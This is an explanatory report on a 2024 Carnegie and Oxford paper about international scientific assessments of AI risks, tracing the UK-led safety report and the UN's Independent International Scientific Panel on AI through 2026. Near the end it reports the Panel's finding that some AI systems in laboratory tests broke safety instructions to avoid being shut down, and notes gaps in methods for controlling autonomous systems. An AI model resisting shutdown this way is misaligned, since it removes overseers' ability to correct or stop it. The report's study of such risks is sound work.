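# The Carnegie and Oxford paper on international scientific assessments of AI's risks

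## The paper and the two assessment efforts it addressed

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* is a policy paper by Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and 22 co-authors on how governments might reach a shared scientific understanding of the risks of artificial intelligence. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, published it on 27 August 2024. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, partnered with Carnegie on the work. Two efforts to build such an understanding were then under way. The British government was sponsoring a report on the safety of the most capable AI systems, under a mandate that was about to expire, and the members of the United Nations were negotiating over a scientific panel of their own. Pouget, Dennis and their co-authors wrote to advise on what each effort should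 become.

The Carnegie and Oxford paper argues that no single institution can lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks, because the qualities this requires, such as speed and broad political support, conflict with one another. It makes three recommendations. The UN should produce a wide-ranging report every few years, with its member governments deeply involved in the writing. A different organisation should host a yearly report on the risks of advanced AI alone, with independent scientists in control of the text. The two efforts should coordinate, but neither should come to depend on the other. The paper defines advanced AI as general-purpose systems that perform strongly across many tasks, and narrow systems that outperform humans at specific ones.

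The argument grew out of a workshop that Carnegie and the Oxford group held in July 2024 for specialists in AI and international relations. It ran under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it or who else attended. The rule helps people speak freely, but it also makes their claims harder for readers to assess. For example, Pouget and colleagues report that AI companies are interested in passing data to scientists through trusted intermediaries. Their source is one unnamed participant, and readers can't judge whether that person was in a position to know.

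The paper also states at the outset that, because it has so many authors, authorship does not imply agreement with every point. Pouget and Dennis contributed equally and randomised the order of their names. Jon Bateman of Carnegie and Robert Trager of Oxford were the other core contributors and did much to bring the workshop about. Carnegie itself takes no position on the matter. It is safest to read the recommendations as the lead authors' case, informed by a workshop, and not as a text that 24 experts endorsed in full.

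### What a scientific assessment is for

A scientific assessment is a report in which experts review existing research for policymakers, without doing new studies. The usual example in this debate is the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. The IPCC says that it reviews the literature on climate change, its impacts and the possible responses, and does not run climate models or take measurements itself (IPCC, 2024). Scientists write its full reports, and government representatives then approve the shorter summary for policymakers line by line (IPCC, *Preparing Reports*).

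Such a report collects findings, and its authors also have to say how far each one can be trusted. IPCC authors use a defined vocabulary of certainty to do this, so that a minister can tell which findings are settled and which are still disputed.

Governments want assessments because states that disagree about the facts have trouble agreeing on what to do. Pouget and colleagues call shared scientific understanding a necessary precondition for past progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation, though no guarantee of cooperation. The history is some evidence for this, but it doesn't quite show that shared understanding was necessary, because assessment and cooperation developed alongside each other in all three fields and nobody can observe what governments would have done without the reports.

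*How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks* (2024), an essay on the AI website of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, tells the climate story more fully. Scientists met at Villach in Austria in 1980 and again in 1985 to discuss a warming climate. Governments created the IPCC in 1988, and in 1995 an IPCC report found "a discernible human influence on global climate". The essay also makes a more modest argument for assessments, and perhaps a better one for AI, that even agreement on what nobody yet knows would be useful, because officials who fear doing both too little and too much have few comfortable options. Much about AI was unknown, and expert estimates of when it would reach given levels of performance differed by decades, in some cases by centuries.

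### From a proposed panel to the Bletchley mandate

The idea of an IPCC for AI was older than the paper, and Carnegie had already published one version of it. In October 2023, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023) set out design principles for a new body. Its seven signatories included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic. They wanted experts from around the world to regularly evaluate what AI systems could do, how their abilities were likely to develop, and the resulting risks to safety and security. Other questions about AI would go to other forums. The panel would protect companies' intellectual property to encourage them to share detailed information, and it would have no power to regulate.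 Its experts would also go beyond assessment by helping to create measures of AI progress where no accepted ones existed.

Suleyman and colleagues named the IPCC as their inspiration, but their principles leave out its most distinctive feature, which is that governments have a say over the text. They wanted as little entanglement with politics as possible. They also left funding and broad international support for later discussion. Pouget and colleagues recommend a yearly report that keeps much of this design. The original design had no way of committing governments to the findings, a job that Pouget and colleagues give to the UN report.

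Five days after Carnegie published the proposal, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The 29 countries represented there, together with the European Union, agreed to support a report on "frontier AI", the summit's term for general-purpose models at or beyond the level of the best then available. The UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to chair the report. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) set out the mandate, which was to summarise the best existing research within a deliberately narrow scope and make no policy recommendations. Britain would supply the secretariat.

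On 1 February 2024, the UK government published detailed rules in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety: principles and procedures*. They gave the chair the final decision on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. An Expert Advisory Panel, with a nominee from each party at Bletchley and one from the UN, would meet at least twice and comment on drafts. A member who still disagreed could have the dissent printed in a footnote or an appendix. In a press release, the government described the principles as inspired by the practice of bodies such as the IPCC. However, government delegates to the IPCC must agree to each line of the summary, while the chair of the AI report could keep a line despite a panel member's objection.

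### The interim report and its four limits

The interim edition appeared in May 2024, in time for the second summit, in Seoul. In *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), Bengio and 74 other experts reviewed what general-purpose AI could do, how researchers test it, what harm it might cause and which technical methods might reduce that harm. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN had nominated the advisory panel. The experts disagreed openly about how fast AI would progress. Some thought a slowdown was by far the most likely outcome, while others considered extremely rapid progress possible or even likely.

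Pouget and colleagues judged this the most significant step so far toward a global understanding of the risks from advanced AI. Some of them had ties to it. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, co-wrote the paper and had been one of the interim report's 16 writers. Trager and Dennis both have posts at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which the report's secretariat thanked for its comments. Aidan Peppin had chaired the programme of the fringe events around Bletchley. On the UN side, Dennis's biography lists her as an adviser to the UN Center for Policy Research. These ties gave the group a close view of both processes and some reason to want them to continue. The group still found four limits in the British-led effort.

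One limitation was that Bengio's team covered only general-purpose AI, which left out most of the AI already affecting people's lives, such as recommendation algorithms and facial recognition. The team acknowledged this and said it had restricted the scope because time was short. It accepted that narrow systems can cause biased hiring decisions, car crashes or harmful medical advice. It also left autonomous weapons to other forums.

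The report dealt with risks and did not try to weigh AI's benefits, although many governments care about the benefits at least as much. Pouget and colleagues illustrate this with the dissent of the Irish panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, who found the general tone "excessively negative". Seoighe's full statement only partly supports their point. He worried that the tone might lead readers to conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would then take less notice of the report. In a second note he asked for more on how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and called the neglect of human rights assessments a significant omission. He did not ask for a chapter on benefits, and much of what he wanted was a wider account of harms and how to prevent them, so his objections concerned the report's scope as much as its balance.

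The third limit was participation. Only a few dozen countries took part, most of them rich, and the UK alone had set the procedures and given the chair full editorial control. The interim report's list of contributors partly answers the complaint about which countries took part, since the nominating countries came from all of the UN's regional groups and included China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. Even so, more than 150 UN members had no nominee, and those that did could only advise.

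Lastly, the writers relied on published sources. They had no way to use classified or proprietary data or to hear from the public. They did cite many papers by AI developers, marked with an asterisk, including some that had not passed peer review. Bengio had excluded private-sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest, but by May 2024 he was already inviting companies and civil society groups to submit evidence for the next edition. This could bring in more views, though companies could still withhold whatever they wanted.

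Pouget and colleagues treat these limits as the unavoidable compromises of a new and urgent project. Two of them, the concentration on advanced AI and the scientists' control of the text, they would even keep in the successor. The harder problem in August 2024 was the calendar. The British rules provided for two editions of a single report and told the secretariat only to "explore options" for later years, and the authors expected the final edition just before a summit in France in February 2025. (The UK did publish it in January 2025, as the *International AI Safety Report*, and agreed to keep running the secretariat until a long-term home was found.)

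### The UN plan in draft

At that point, the UN's plan was a few lines in the long negotiating text of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement among UN members on digital cooperation that covers topics from internet access for schools to data governance. Governments meant to adopt the compact at a summit in September 2024. A UN advisory body on AI had made a similar recommendation in an interim report. Pouget and colleagues therefore took it as settled that the UN should act, and asked what it should do and how others could complement it.

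The text was changing as they worked. In the draft of 26 June 2024, *Global Digital Compact: rev. 2*, governments would commit themselves to an International Scientific Panel on AI, with balanced geographic representation, to carry out independent assessments of AI's impacts and risks. The panel "will issue annual reports", and these would inform a yearly dialogue among governments on how to govern AI. The next version, *GDC Rev 3*, of 11 July, went out under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless some state objects before a deadline. It differed in ways that matter for the paper:

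| | Draft of 26 June | Draft of 11 July |
|---|---|---|
| What the panel assesses | Impacts and risks | Impacts, risks and opportunities |
| How often it reports | Every year | No frequency given |
| Link to the governments' dialogue | The panel's reports "would" inform it | The panel's work "could" inform it |
| Who settles the panel's terms | Two co-facilitators, who consult governments and others | Two co-facilitators, through an intergovernmental process, with others consulted |

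In August, Pouget and colleagues described the proposal as a panel to produce annual assessments of AI risks, which fits the June draft better than the July one. The negotiators had already moved some way toward the paper's recommendation that the UN body cover a broader subject and have no duty to report each year. Both drafts covered only non-military uses of AI. The interim safety report had also excluded autonomous weapons, so neither effort was going to assess them.

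UN members adopted the Compact, including the panel, in September 2024, according to Digital Watch's account of the later negotiations. The adopted text, which the UN's telecommunications agency reproduces, keeps the three kinds of assessment from the July draft and still does not set how often the panel should report. Governments had also not yet decided who would sit on the panel or whether they would have to approve what it wrote. They settled the terms in August 2025, and the 40-member panel released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, according to Rebecca Finlay (2026) in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*.

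## Why the paper says one body cannot do the whole job

Pouget and colleagues first describe their ideal assessment. It would appear at least once a year, meet high scientific standards and cover every important issue. Its authors would use current data and draw on academics, officials, civil society and industry from around the world. Policymakers would rely on it because it addressed the decisions they face, but it would make no recommendations, because those would entangle it in international politics and damage its scientific credibility. Each of these aims is difficult alone, and Pouget and colleagues claim that they also conflict with one another.

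The Carnegie and Oxford paper finds conflicts over the report's scope, its sources and who controls its text. These conflicts are real, but some are better reasons than others for having two organisations.

### What the report should cover

Limiting a report to advanced AI implies that the technology's risks are the top priority. Many governments worry more about missing the economic gains, or about depending on technology that others own. Pouget and colleagues include low-income countries in this group, along with China and France, which want to build up their own AI industries. If such countries weren't involved, the findings might lead to little action. A broad report could keep them involved, but it would take longer to write and give governments more to disagree about. Britain and the United States might then object that other topics were drawing attention away from the risks.

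The evidence for this is mixed. In July 2024, UN negotiators added "opportunities" to their panel's subject, which is consistent with many governments wanting more than a report on risks. But China, India, Kenya and others had already nominated advisers to the narrow British-led report. Nominating an adviser takes little effort, though, and doesn't commit anyone to act on what the scientists find.

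Breadth also slows a report only if all its parts have to be finished together. Pouget and colleagues suggest that the UN could divide its work among several groups, and a group on advanced AI could publish sooner than the others. This division would help less if governments had to approve every chapter, because they could hold up one chapter to win concessions on another. Much of the conflict over scope therefore depends on who approves the text.

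### Where the evidence comes from

Official assessments have traditionally relied on peer-reviewed papers and data from member states. But AI researchers often publish important work without waiting for peer review, and companies own much of the newest data on what AI systems can do and how people use them. To illustrate the companies' role, Pouget and colleagues note that industry produced 51 notable AI models in 2023, while academia produced 15. The same count appears in *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*.

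A more recent count, in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, lists 87 notable models from industry and one from academia for 2025. The database behind these figures gains old models as well as new ones, so the two years are not strictly comparable, but the shift towards industry is clear. Developers also withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

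More academic research would not fill the gap. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) reports that evidence on what people use general-purpose models for remained very thin, even though NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, received over 25,000 submissions in 2025. It proposes that the conference itself synthesize the evidence.

As a remedy, Pouget and colleagues propose a trusted intermediary between companies and scientists. Companies would give it material such as test results, usage figures and records of observed effects. Under rules agreed with the companies, the intermediary would filter, combine and anonymise this material, then publish it. Governments could encourage honest disclosure by requiring reports or by offering legal protection (a "safe harbour") to companies that disclose in good faith. The precedents are an association of nuclear operators,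 the centres through which companies in the same sector warn each other of threats, and the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers obtain data from the largest online platforms.

The Digital Services Act legally requires platforms to share data, while an intermediary that depends on goodwill receives only what companies choose to send. Anonymity is also hard to provide when few companies work at the frontier, because readers could often guess which developer a striking figure came from. An average across three or four developers might hide a worrying figure from one of them.

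Two years later, experts were still asking for such a body. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants wanted a third party, independent of both government and industry, to help companies share information. Their model was NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. They also favoured tiered disclosure, in which a wide audience would see general findings but only trusted technical bodies would see detailed attack scenarios.

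Independent evaluators have meanwhile taken on part of the job. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, said in its *Progress Report* (2025) that it aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessment of near-term loss-of-control risk across the industry. In November 2026 it published a study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes that study as heavily redacted. The study gave outsiders information they could not have found in the published literature, but they have to take the redacted parts on trust.

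None of this favours two organisations over one. Both of the proposed reports would need company data, and one intermediary could supply them both.

### How quickly a report goes out of date

The case for a separate yearly report rests heavily on speed, and METR's work offers a way to put numbers on it. METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the system completes with 50% probability. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people two hours. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, as Newsroom America reports. In METR's update of November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are still growing fast and becoming harder to measure.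 The table below assumes a slightly quicker rate than the original chart, one doubling every 3.6 months, which makes ten doublings in three years. The growth over any period is then 2 raised to the number of months divided by 3.6:

| Time elapsed | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | about 3 times |
| 1 year | 3.3 | about 10 times |
| 3 years | 10 | about 1,000 times |
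| 6 years | 20 | about 1 million times |

Six years is the midpoint of the five to seven years that Pouget and colleagues give for an IPCC cycle. The last row would turn a one-hour horizon into roughly 120 years of nonstop work. It is not a forecast, and nobody can time a person on a task that long. But it shows that authors starting a six-year cycle could not know what kind of technology they would be describing at the end.

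The one-year figure is better supported. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% change either way in the assumed doubling time would put a year's growth between eightfold and thirteenfold. The horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

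A tenfold longer time horizon also doesn't mean a tenfold gain in ability, let alone in danger. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Progress is uneven across kinds of work, too. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. And the harm a system does depends on who uses it and how well others defend themselves, which time horizons don't measure.

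So the calculation supports a faster timetable for findings about capabilities. It gives less support to one for everything else a UN report might cover, such as the effects of older systems already in wide use. It also shows a problem with the yearly report. If the cutoff for new evidence were six months before publication, the time horizons in the report would be out of date by a factor of three on the day it appeared. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe faced the same difficulty with models of AI risk. They did not settle how often to update the models, but generally agreed that new evidence, such as the release of a much more capable system, should prompt an update without waiting for a fixed date.

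### Who controls the text

Scientific quality alone does not persuade governments to act on a report. Pouget and colleagues argue that officials are more likely to accept an assessment's conclusions if they helped draft it. But their involvement takes time, and it lets political interests weaken the findings. This risk is greatest where there is the least evidence, for example when authors have to estimate how likely a future scenario is. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic to reach a compromise.

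The workshop participants liked the idea of an IPCC for AI, in which many groups would build their own risk models and one body would draw the results together, but they thought the need for consensus had exposed the IPCC to political pressure. Jackson and colleagues add that its reports have understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. This is weak evidence of political interference, because a central estimate will always sit below the upper range and scientists can be cautious without pressure from governments. The expectation that an AI body would face similar pressure is more convincing, because companies and rival states both have reasons to want the risks played down.

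A small expert body has the opposite weakness, since it may fail to win trust or obtain the information it needs. Jackson and colleagues conclude that designers should work out which arrangement suits which decision instead of looking for a single best one. Pouget and colleagues took a similar position in 2024, and the two papers share no authors. But both papers draw on the opinions of workshop participants, so their agreement is not strong evidence that the trade-off works as they describe.

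The trade-off may also be less strict than it looks, since governments that distrust each other might more readily accept a text that none of them had edited. Still, of all the conflicts, this one gives the best reason for two separate reports, because a single text can't both require governments' approval and be free of it.

### Whether shared science has to come first

Pouget and colleagues take on these difficulties because they think cooperation requires shared scientific understanding. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is a difficult case for that view. In it, governments agreed to limit CFCs, industrial chemicals used in products such as spray cans. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann has argued for two decades that they did so before the science was settled, and that the founders of the IPCC drew the wrong lesson from the treaty's success.

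According to Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, no commonly accepted explanation of the ozone hole existed when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The United States had partly banned CFCs in spray cans ten years earlier, when the model calculations were still in dispute. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators, told the US Senate that the dangers rested "on scientific theories rather than on proven facts" (Benedick, 2005). In climate policy, by contrast, a large scientific consensus produced much more modest agreements, as Grundmann (2006) observes in *Ozone and climate*. At The Hague in 2000, delegations broadly accepted the science but still could not agree on how to cut emissions.

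The critics disagree about what led to the ozone treaty. Grundmann credits public expectations, which campaigning scientists and the American government helped build. Pielke (2012), like Grundmann, rejects the idea that scientific certainty led to public demand and then to a treaty, but argues that public opinion was not an important factor. Others give scientists a central role. *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago*, from GESDA, a science-diplomacy foundation in Geneva, describes the atmospheric scientists of the time as what Peter Haas called an epistemic community, a group of experts who share policy goals as well as scientific beliefs.

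One part of Grundmann's own history supports Pouget and colleagues. In the early 1980s, six separate official reports covered ozone. Robert Watson, a scientist who later played a key role in the IPCC, told Grundmann that industry and others dwelt on the differences between them. Watson led an effort to replace them with one international assessment, which came out in 1986, the year before the treaty. Governments therefore had a common account of the problem when they acted, even though it left some things unexplained. The ozone case shows that governments can act without full scientific agreement, but they may well need a shared view of what is known and what is still in doubt.

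The ozone case also offers little direct guidance on AI. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, calls ozone a "tame" problem, with a recognisable solution, and argues against loose talk of learning from Montreal. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and cheap substitutes were becoming available. Frontier AI development is also fairly concentrated, but AI is used across whole economies, most governments want more of it, and there is no agreed measure of success. In those respects it is more like climate change, where wide agreement on the science has not been enough to solve the problem.

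### Two bodies, or two reports from one

Even if one report cannot be both fast and negotiated, one organisation might still be able to publish a report of each kind. The IPCC already issues full reports by scientists alongside summaries that governments approve, although both follow the same slow cycle. Pouget and colleagues point out that the OECD publishes yearly expert-led economic reports even though it generally operates by consensus among its member governments.

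Pouget and colleagues give three reasons for keeping the report on advanced AI out of the UN. The UN would have to spread its resources over many AI issues, and it has no secretariat as knowledgeable as the UK's AI Safety Institute, which supported the interim report. More money and better recruitment could reduce both problems. The third problem is harder to address. Running a political process alongside the independent one could compromise the scientists' independence, because the governments negotiating the political text would have influence over the budget and staff of the scientific one. An outside host would have its own funders, though, so moving the report would only change who could apply pressure.

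Separation also has a drawback that Pouget and colleagues hardly discuss. Watson's experience with ozone suggests that governments or companies opposed to regulation could exploit any disagreement between two official reports on AI. Close coordination might prevent this, but it would bring back some of the delay and political pressure that separation was meant to avoid.

The paper concedes that the UN could conceivably host the independent report too, as it does with UNSCEAR, the UN committee on atomic radiation, whose reports governments review but do not approve. If only one process were possible, the paper says, a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most viable option. It doesn't explain this choice, which fits awkwardly with its warning that a purely technical UN process, led by scientists, could dilute the material on AI's risks and still fail to win the acceptance that comes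 from involving governments. The likeliest explanation is that the paper values the UN's near-universal membership enough to accept a weaker report. If so, its case for two bodies depends on governments being willing to pay for both.

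## Government approval or independent experts: the model for the UN report

Pouget and colleagues recommend that the UN's half of the plan be a broad report that scientists and government officials would write together over several years. They see the UN's ability to bring policymakers together as its main advantage over other hosts. They also think that reaching agreement has political value whatever the report finds, because the people involved would later take part in other international talks, domestic policymaking and AI development.

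Member states would settle the scope by compromise. The paper suggests favouring the issues that most need international coordination and avoiding topics that other international processes already cover. The working groups would keep the report useful to countries at every level of AI development, and each would find outside partners who know its field.

### Three ways of involving governments

The main model is the IPCC. Its working groups cover the physical science of climate change, impacts and adaptation, and mitigation, which means limiting the change itself. The scientists in these groups rely on peer-reviewed research, and 195 governments take part in approving their summaries line by line, which makes it hard for a government to disown the text later. Governments must contribute a good deal of money and expertise to each cycle of five to seven years. In return, Pouget and colleagues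 argue, the IPCC's findings pass directly into national and international policy.

IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity and ecosystems, is more flexible than the IPCC. Member states help to set the objectives, scope and outline of each assessment. They also approve its summary, though usually in less detail than at the IPCC. Working groups form and dissolve as needed. Their authors may use indigenous and local knowledge, as well as government and nonprofit reports that no journal has reviewed, if they judge these relevant and credible. An assessment takes about three years, according to Tony Oweke in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Pouget and colleagues think this flexibility has made IPBES less consistent and less relevant to policy. They cite a 2019 review that suggested it do more to engage strategic stakeholders and feed into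 policy.

Governments have the lightest role at UNSCEAR, the committee on atomic radiation. They supply data, commission reports and comment on drafts, but they don't approve the final versions. The UN General Assembly then adds some authority by passing resolutions that acknowledge the reports. Pouget and colleagues doubt that this model would work for AI. Radiation science is fairly stable, only 31 countries sit on the committee, and it doesn't address safety standards or the economic benefits of nuclear technology. AI changes quickly and matters to every country's economy and security.

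These are good reasons to expect more political trouble over AI than over radiation, but weaker reasons to give governments a veto. The features of AI that make government support more necessary also make approval harder to get. If the science moves fast, a text that takes years to approve loses much of its value, and if governments have a lot of money and power at stake, they have more reason to fight over the wording.

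### Deadlock at the IPCC

Pouget and colleagues concede that the IPCC model may be too ambitious. Similar bodies have been less influential, the IPCC has become more politicised, and intergovernmental institutions have increasingly become deadlocked. In Aberystwyth University's *Inside the political struggle at the IPCC* (2024), a researcher who has studied the panel for 15 years writes that line-by-line approval has led to whole sections being deleted and to open conflict between scientists and delegates. Governments also decide whether the IPCC produces a report.

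Governments have since shown that they can delay a report without changing its contents. Under the Paris Agreement, they will finish the second global stocktake, a formal review of climate action, in late 2028. They disagree about whether all three of the IPCC's next main reports should come out in time for it. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports that a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026 was the sixth in a row to end without a timetable, although the authors were already well into their drafts. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that argued most strongly for publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation after the stocktake. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty".

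The case for waiting is partly practical. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, points out that the IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025 and that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Meeting that date would leave less than three years for the work, which Bomzan calls unprecedented. By the end of the Addis Ababa meeting, delegates had narrowed the choice to four timetables. Under all four, the report on physical science would come out in April or May 2028. The other two reports would come out by September 2028 under the fastest timetable, and in April and July 2029 under the slowest.

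In October the governments also failed to agree on a budget, which left the IPCC with what Carbon Brief calls a "serious funding crisis". Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that they agreed on the 2027 budget at a resumed session in December but put off the timetable again. Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, had warned that publishing everything by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026.

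A UN report on AI with the same structure would be open to the same tactics, and a year's delay would do more damage to it than to a climate report, because AI changes much faster.

### What the General Assembly set up

UN members chose a different design. On 26 August 2025 they adopted resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its terms match the advice on subject matter and depart from it on almost everything else:

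| | Advice of Pouget and colleagues | Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Scientists and governments together | 40 experts, serving in a personal capacity for three years |
| Timing | A cycle of several years | One summary report a year, plus thematic briefs when the Panel sees a need |
| Subject | A wide range of risks and benefits | Opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military domain |
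| Role of governments | Approval of the summary, as at the IPCC | A discussion with the co-chairs in the General Assembly, up to twice a year |

The reports must be relevant to policy without prescribing any. Unlike the IPCC and IPBES, the UN Panel has no plenary of member states to govern it. The UN does not review or approve the Panel's findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Of the three models, the Panel is therefore closest to UNSCEAR, the one Pouget and colleagues thought would suit AI less well. Governments have the right to comment on UNSCEAR's drafts, but the resolution does not give them that right for the Panel's.

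Governments kept some influence in other ways. The General Assembly appoints the members from a list that the Secretary-General recommends, with at most two from any one country or institution. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the first Panel. The General Assembly also gave the Panel no budget of its own. In the resolution, it asked the Secretary-General to find staff within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. The first donors were Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund, the Omidyar Network. The General Assembly may also decide in 2027 whether the Panel's terms should continue. These powers don't let anyone change the report's wording, but experts who want the Panel to survive have reason to keep them in mind.

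Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI before he joined the Council, describes how this came about. His bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a greater role in nominating experts. The richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence. Everyone agreed to keep technology companies out, although Oweke notes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that four of the Panel's 40 members work mainly for large American ones. The negotiators could not agree on more detailed rules, so they adopted a vague text that did not specify how the Panel should make decisions or handle disagreement. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides these matters.

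Oweke was on one side of this argument, and negotiators on the other side might dispute his description of their position. But his account suggests that the IPCC model had little support. The developing countries, which had most to gain from a say in the process, asked for guidance on administration and for nominations, and Oweke does not report that they sought the right to approve the text. Pouget and colleagues correctly predicted that many governments would want to be involved, but these governments seem to have wanted much less involvement than the paper recommended.

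Governments also wanted to keep the UN's own agencies at a distance, because those agencies compete for money and for responsibility over AI. Oweke writes that member states did not want to place the secretariat in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on a group of agencies. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from other agencies, but it does not direct the scientific work.

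### The vote on the members

The resolution passed by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 appointments. The General Assembly approved them by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay joined the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

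The American delegate called the Panel and the yearly governmental dialogue on AI attached to it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Panel has no power to regulate, so she was objecting to what it might lead to. Ukraine supported the Panel but had reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian institutions, including a large state-owned bank.

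Those who voted in favour wanted different things from the Panel. China asked it to make capacity-building a core issue, meaning help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. The European Union stressed scientific excellence and independence. The British delegate urged the members to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and managing differences of opinion. The negotiators had not put such rules in the resolution, so in effect this left the experts to write them.

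American opposition matters more than the lopsided count suggests, because most leading AI developers are American. Following the paper's advice probably would not have prevented it. Line-by-line approval would have given the United States a veto over the summary, but its government objects to any UN role in AI and would probably have rejected an intergovernmental panel too, or used the veto freely.

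### The preliminary report

The panel's 40 members first met on 3 March 2026 and had a report ready for release on 1 July. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes the process as three months of intensive work, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

Its findings fall into seven domains:

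- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- cultural and individual flourishing, including child safety
- management, governance and reliability

This is roughly the breadth that Pouget and colleagues wanted. The Panel reports, for example, that AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and that the benefit depended on an existing network for follow-up care. On jobs, it cites a relative fall of about 15% in employment among young American workers in occupations exposed to AI, but also Danish data that show almost no effect, and concludes that the overall pattern is still unclear. The Panel still focuses mainly on general-purpose systems.

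The Panel did not soften the material on risk. It warns that the gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage it "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that some systems in laboratory tests have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also finds that companies largely design the safety tests of their own products, and that outside experts mostly see the results the companies choose to share.

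Working quickly limited the report. The members call it preliminary and admit that it leaves out many risks and opportunities. They also had to rely on a good deal of material that no journal had reviewed. The 386 numbered references include many preprints, as well as publications by AI developers. In this respect the Panel works more like IPBES than the IPCC.

The public reception was warm. At the launch the Secretary-General, António Guterres, told governments "do not wait", according to UN News (2026). Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, contrasted the Panel's wide membership with a G7 summit the month before, where heads of state and technology executives met while the rest of the world looked on. But Guterres had picked the Panel's members, and Finlay argues in the same article for wider participation in AI governance. We can't infer from their approval how a sceptical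 finance ministry or a rival government will treat the findings.

### How the Panel should measure risk

A yearly report also needs a way to show whether things are getting better or worse. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University raised this problem in *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), which The Global Observatory published before the Panel had any members. She notes that one catalogue of AI risks already had 1,600 entries, and that without a method the Panel could repeat each year, nobody could tell whether policies were working.

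Fournier-Tombs compares four methods of assessing risk that the UN uses elsewhere. UN bodies can assess a risk globally, which is consistent but may miss local conditions. They can assess it country by country, as they do with hunger, where passing a set threshold can trigger help. This allows comparison between countries but takes a lot of staff and money. Governments can assess themselves and report back, as they do on epidemics and nuclear safety, though the quality varies and some reports arrive late or incomplete. The UN can also publish the data and leave each country to analyse it. She advises the Panel to begin with a global assessment and add national ones over time. Existing observatories at the OECD and UNESCO could do part of the work.

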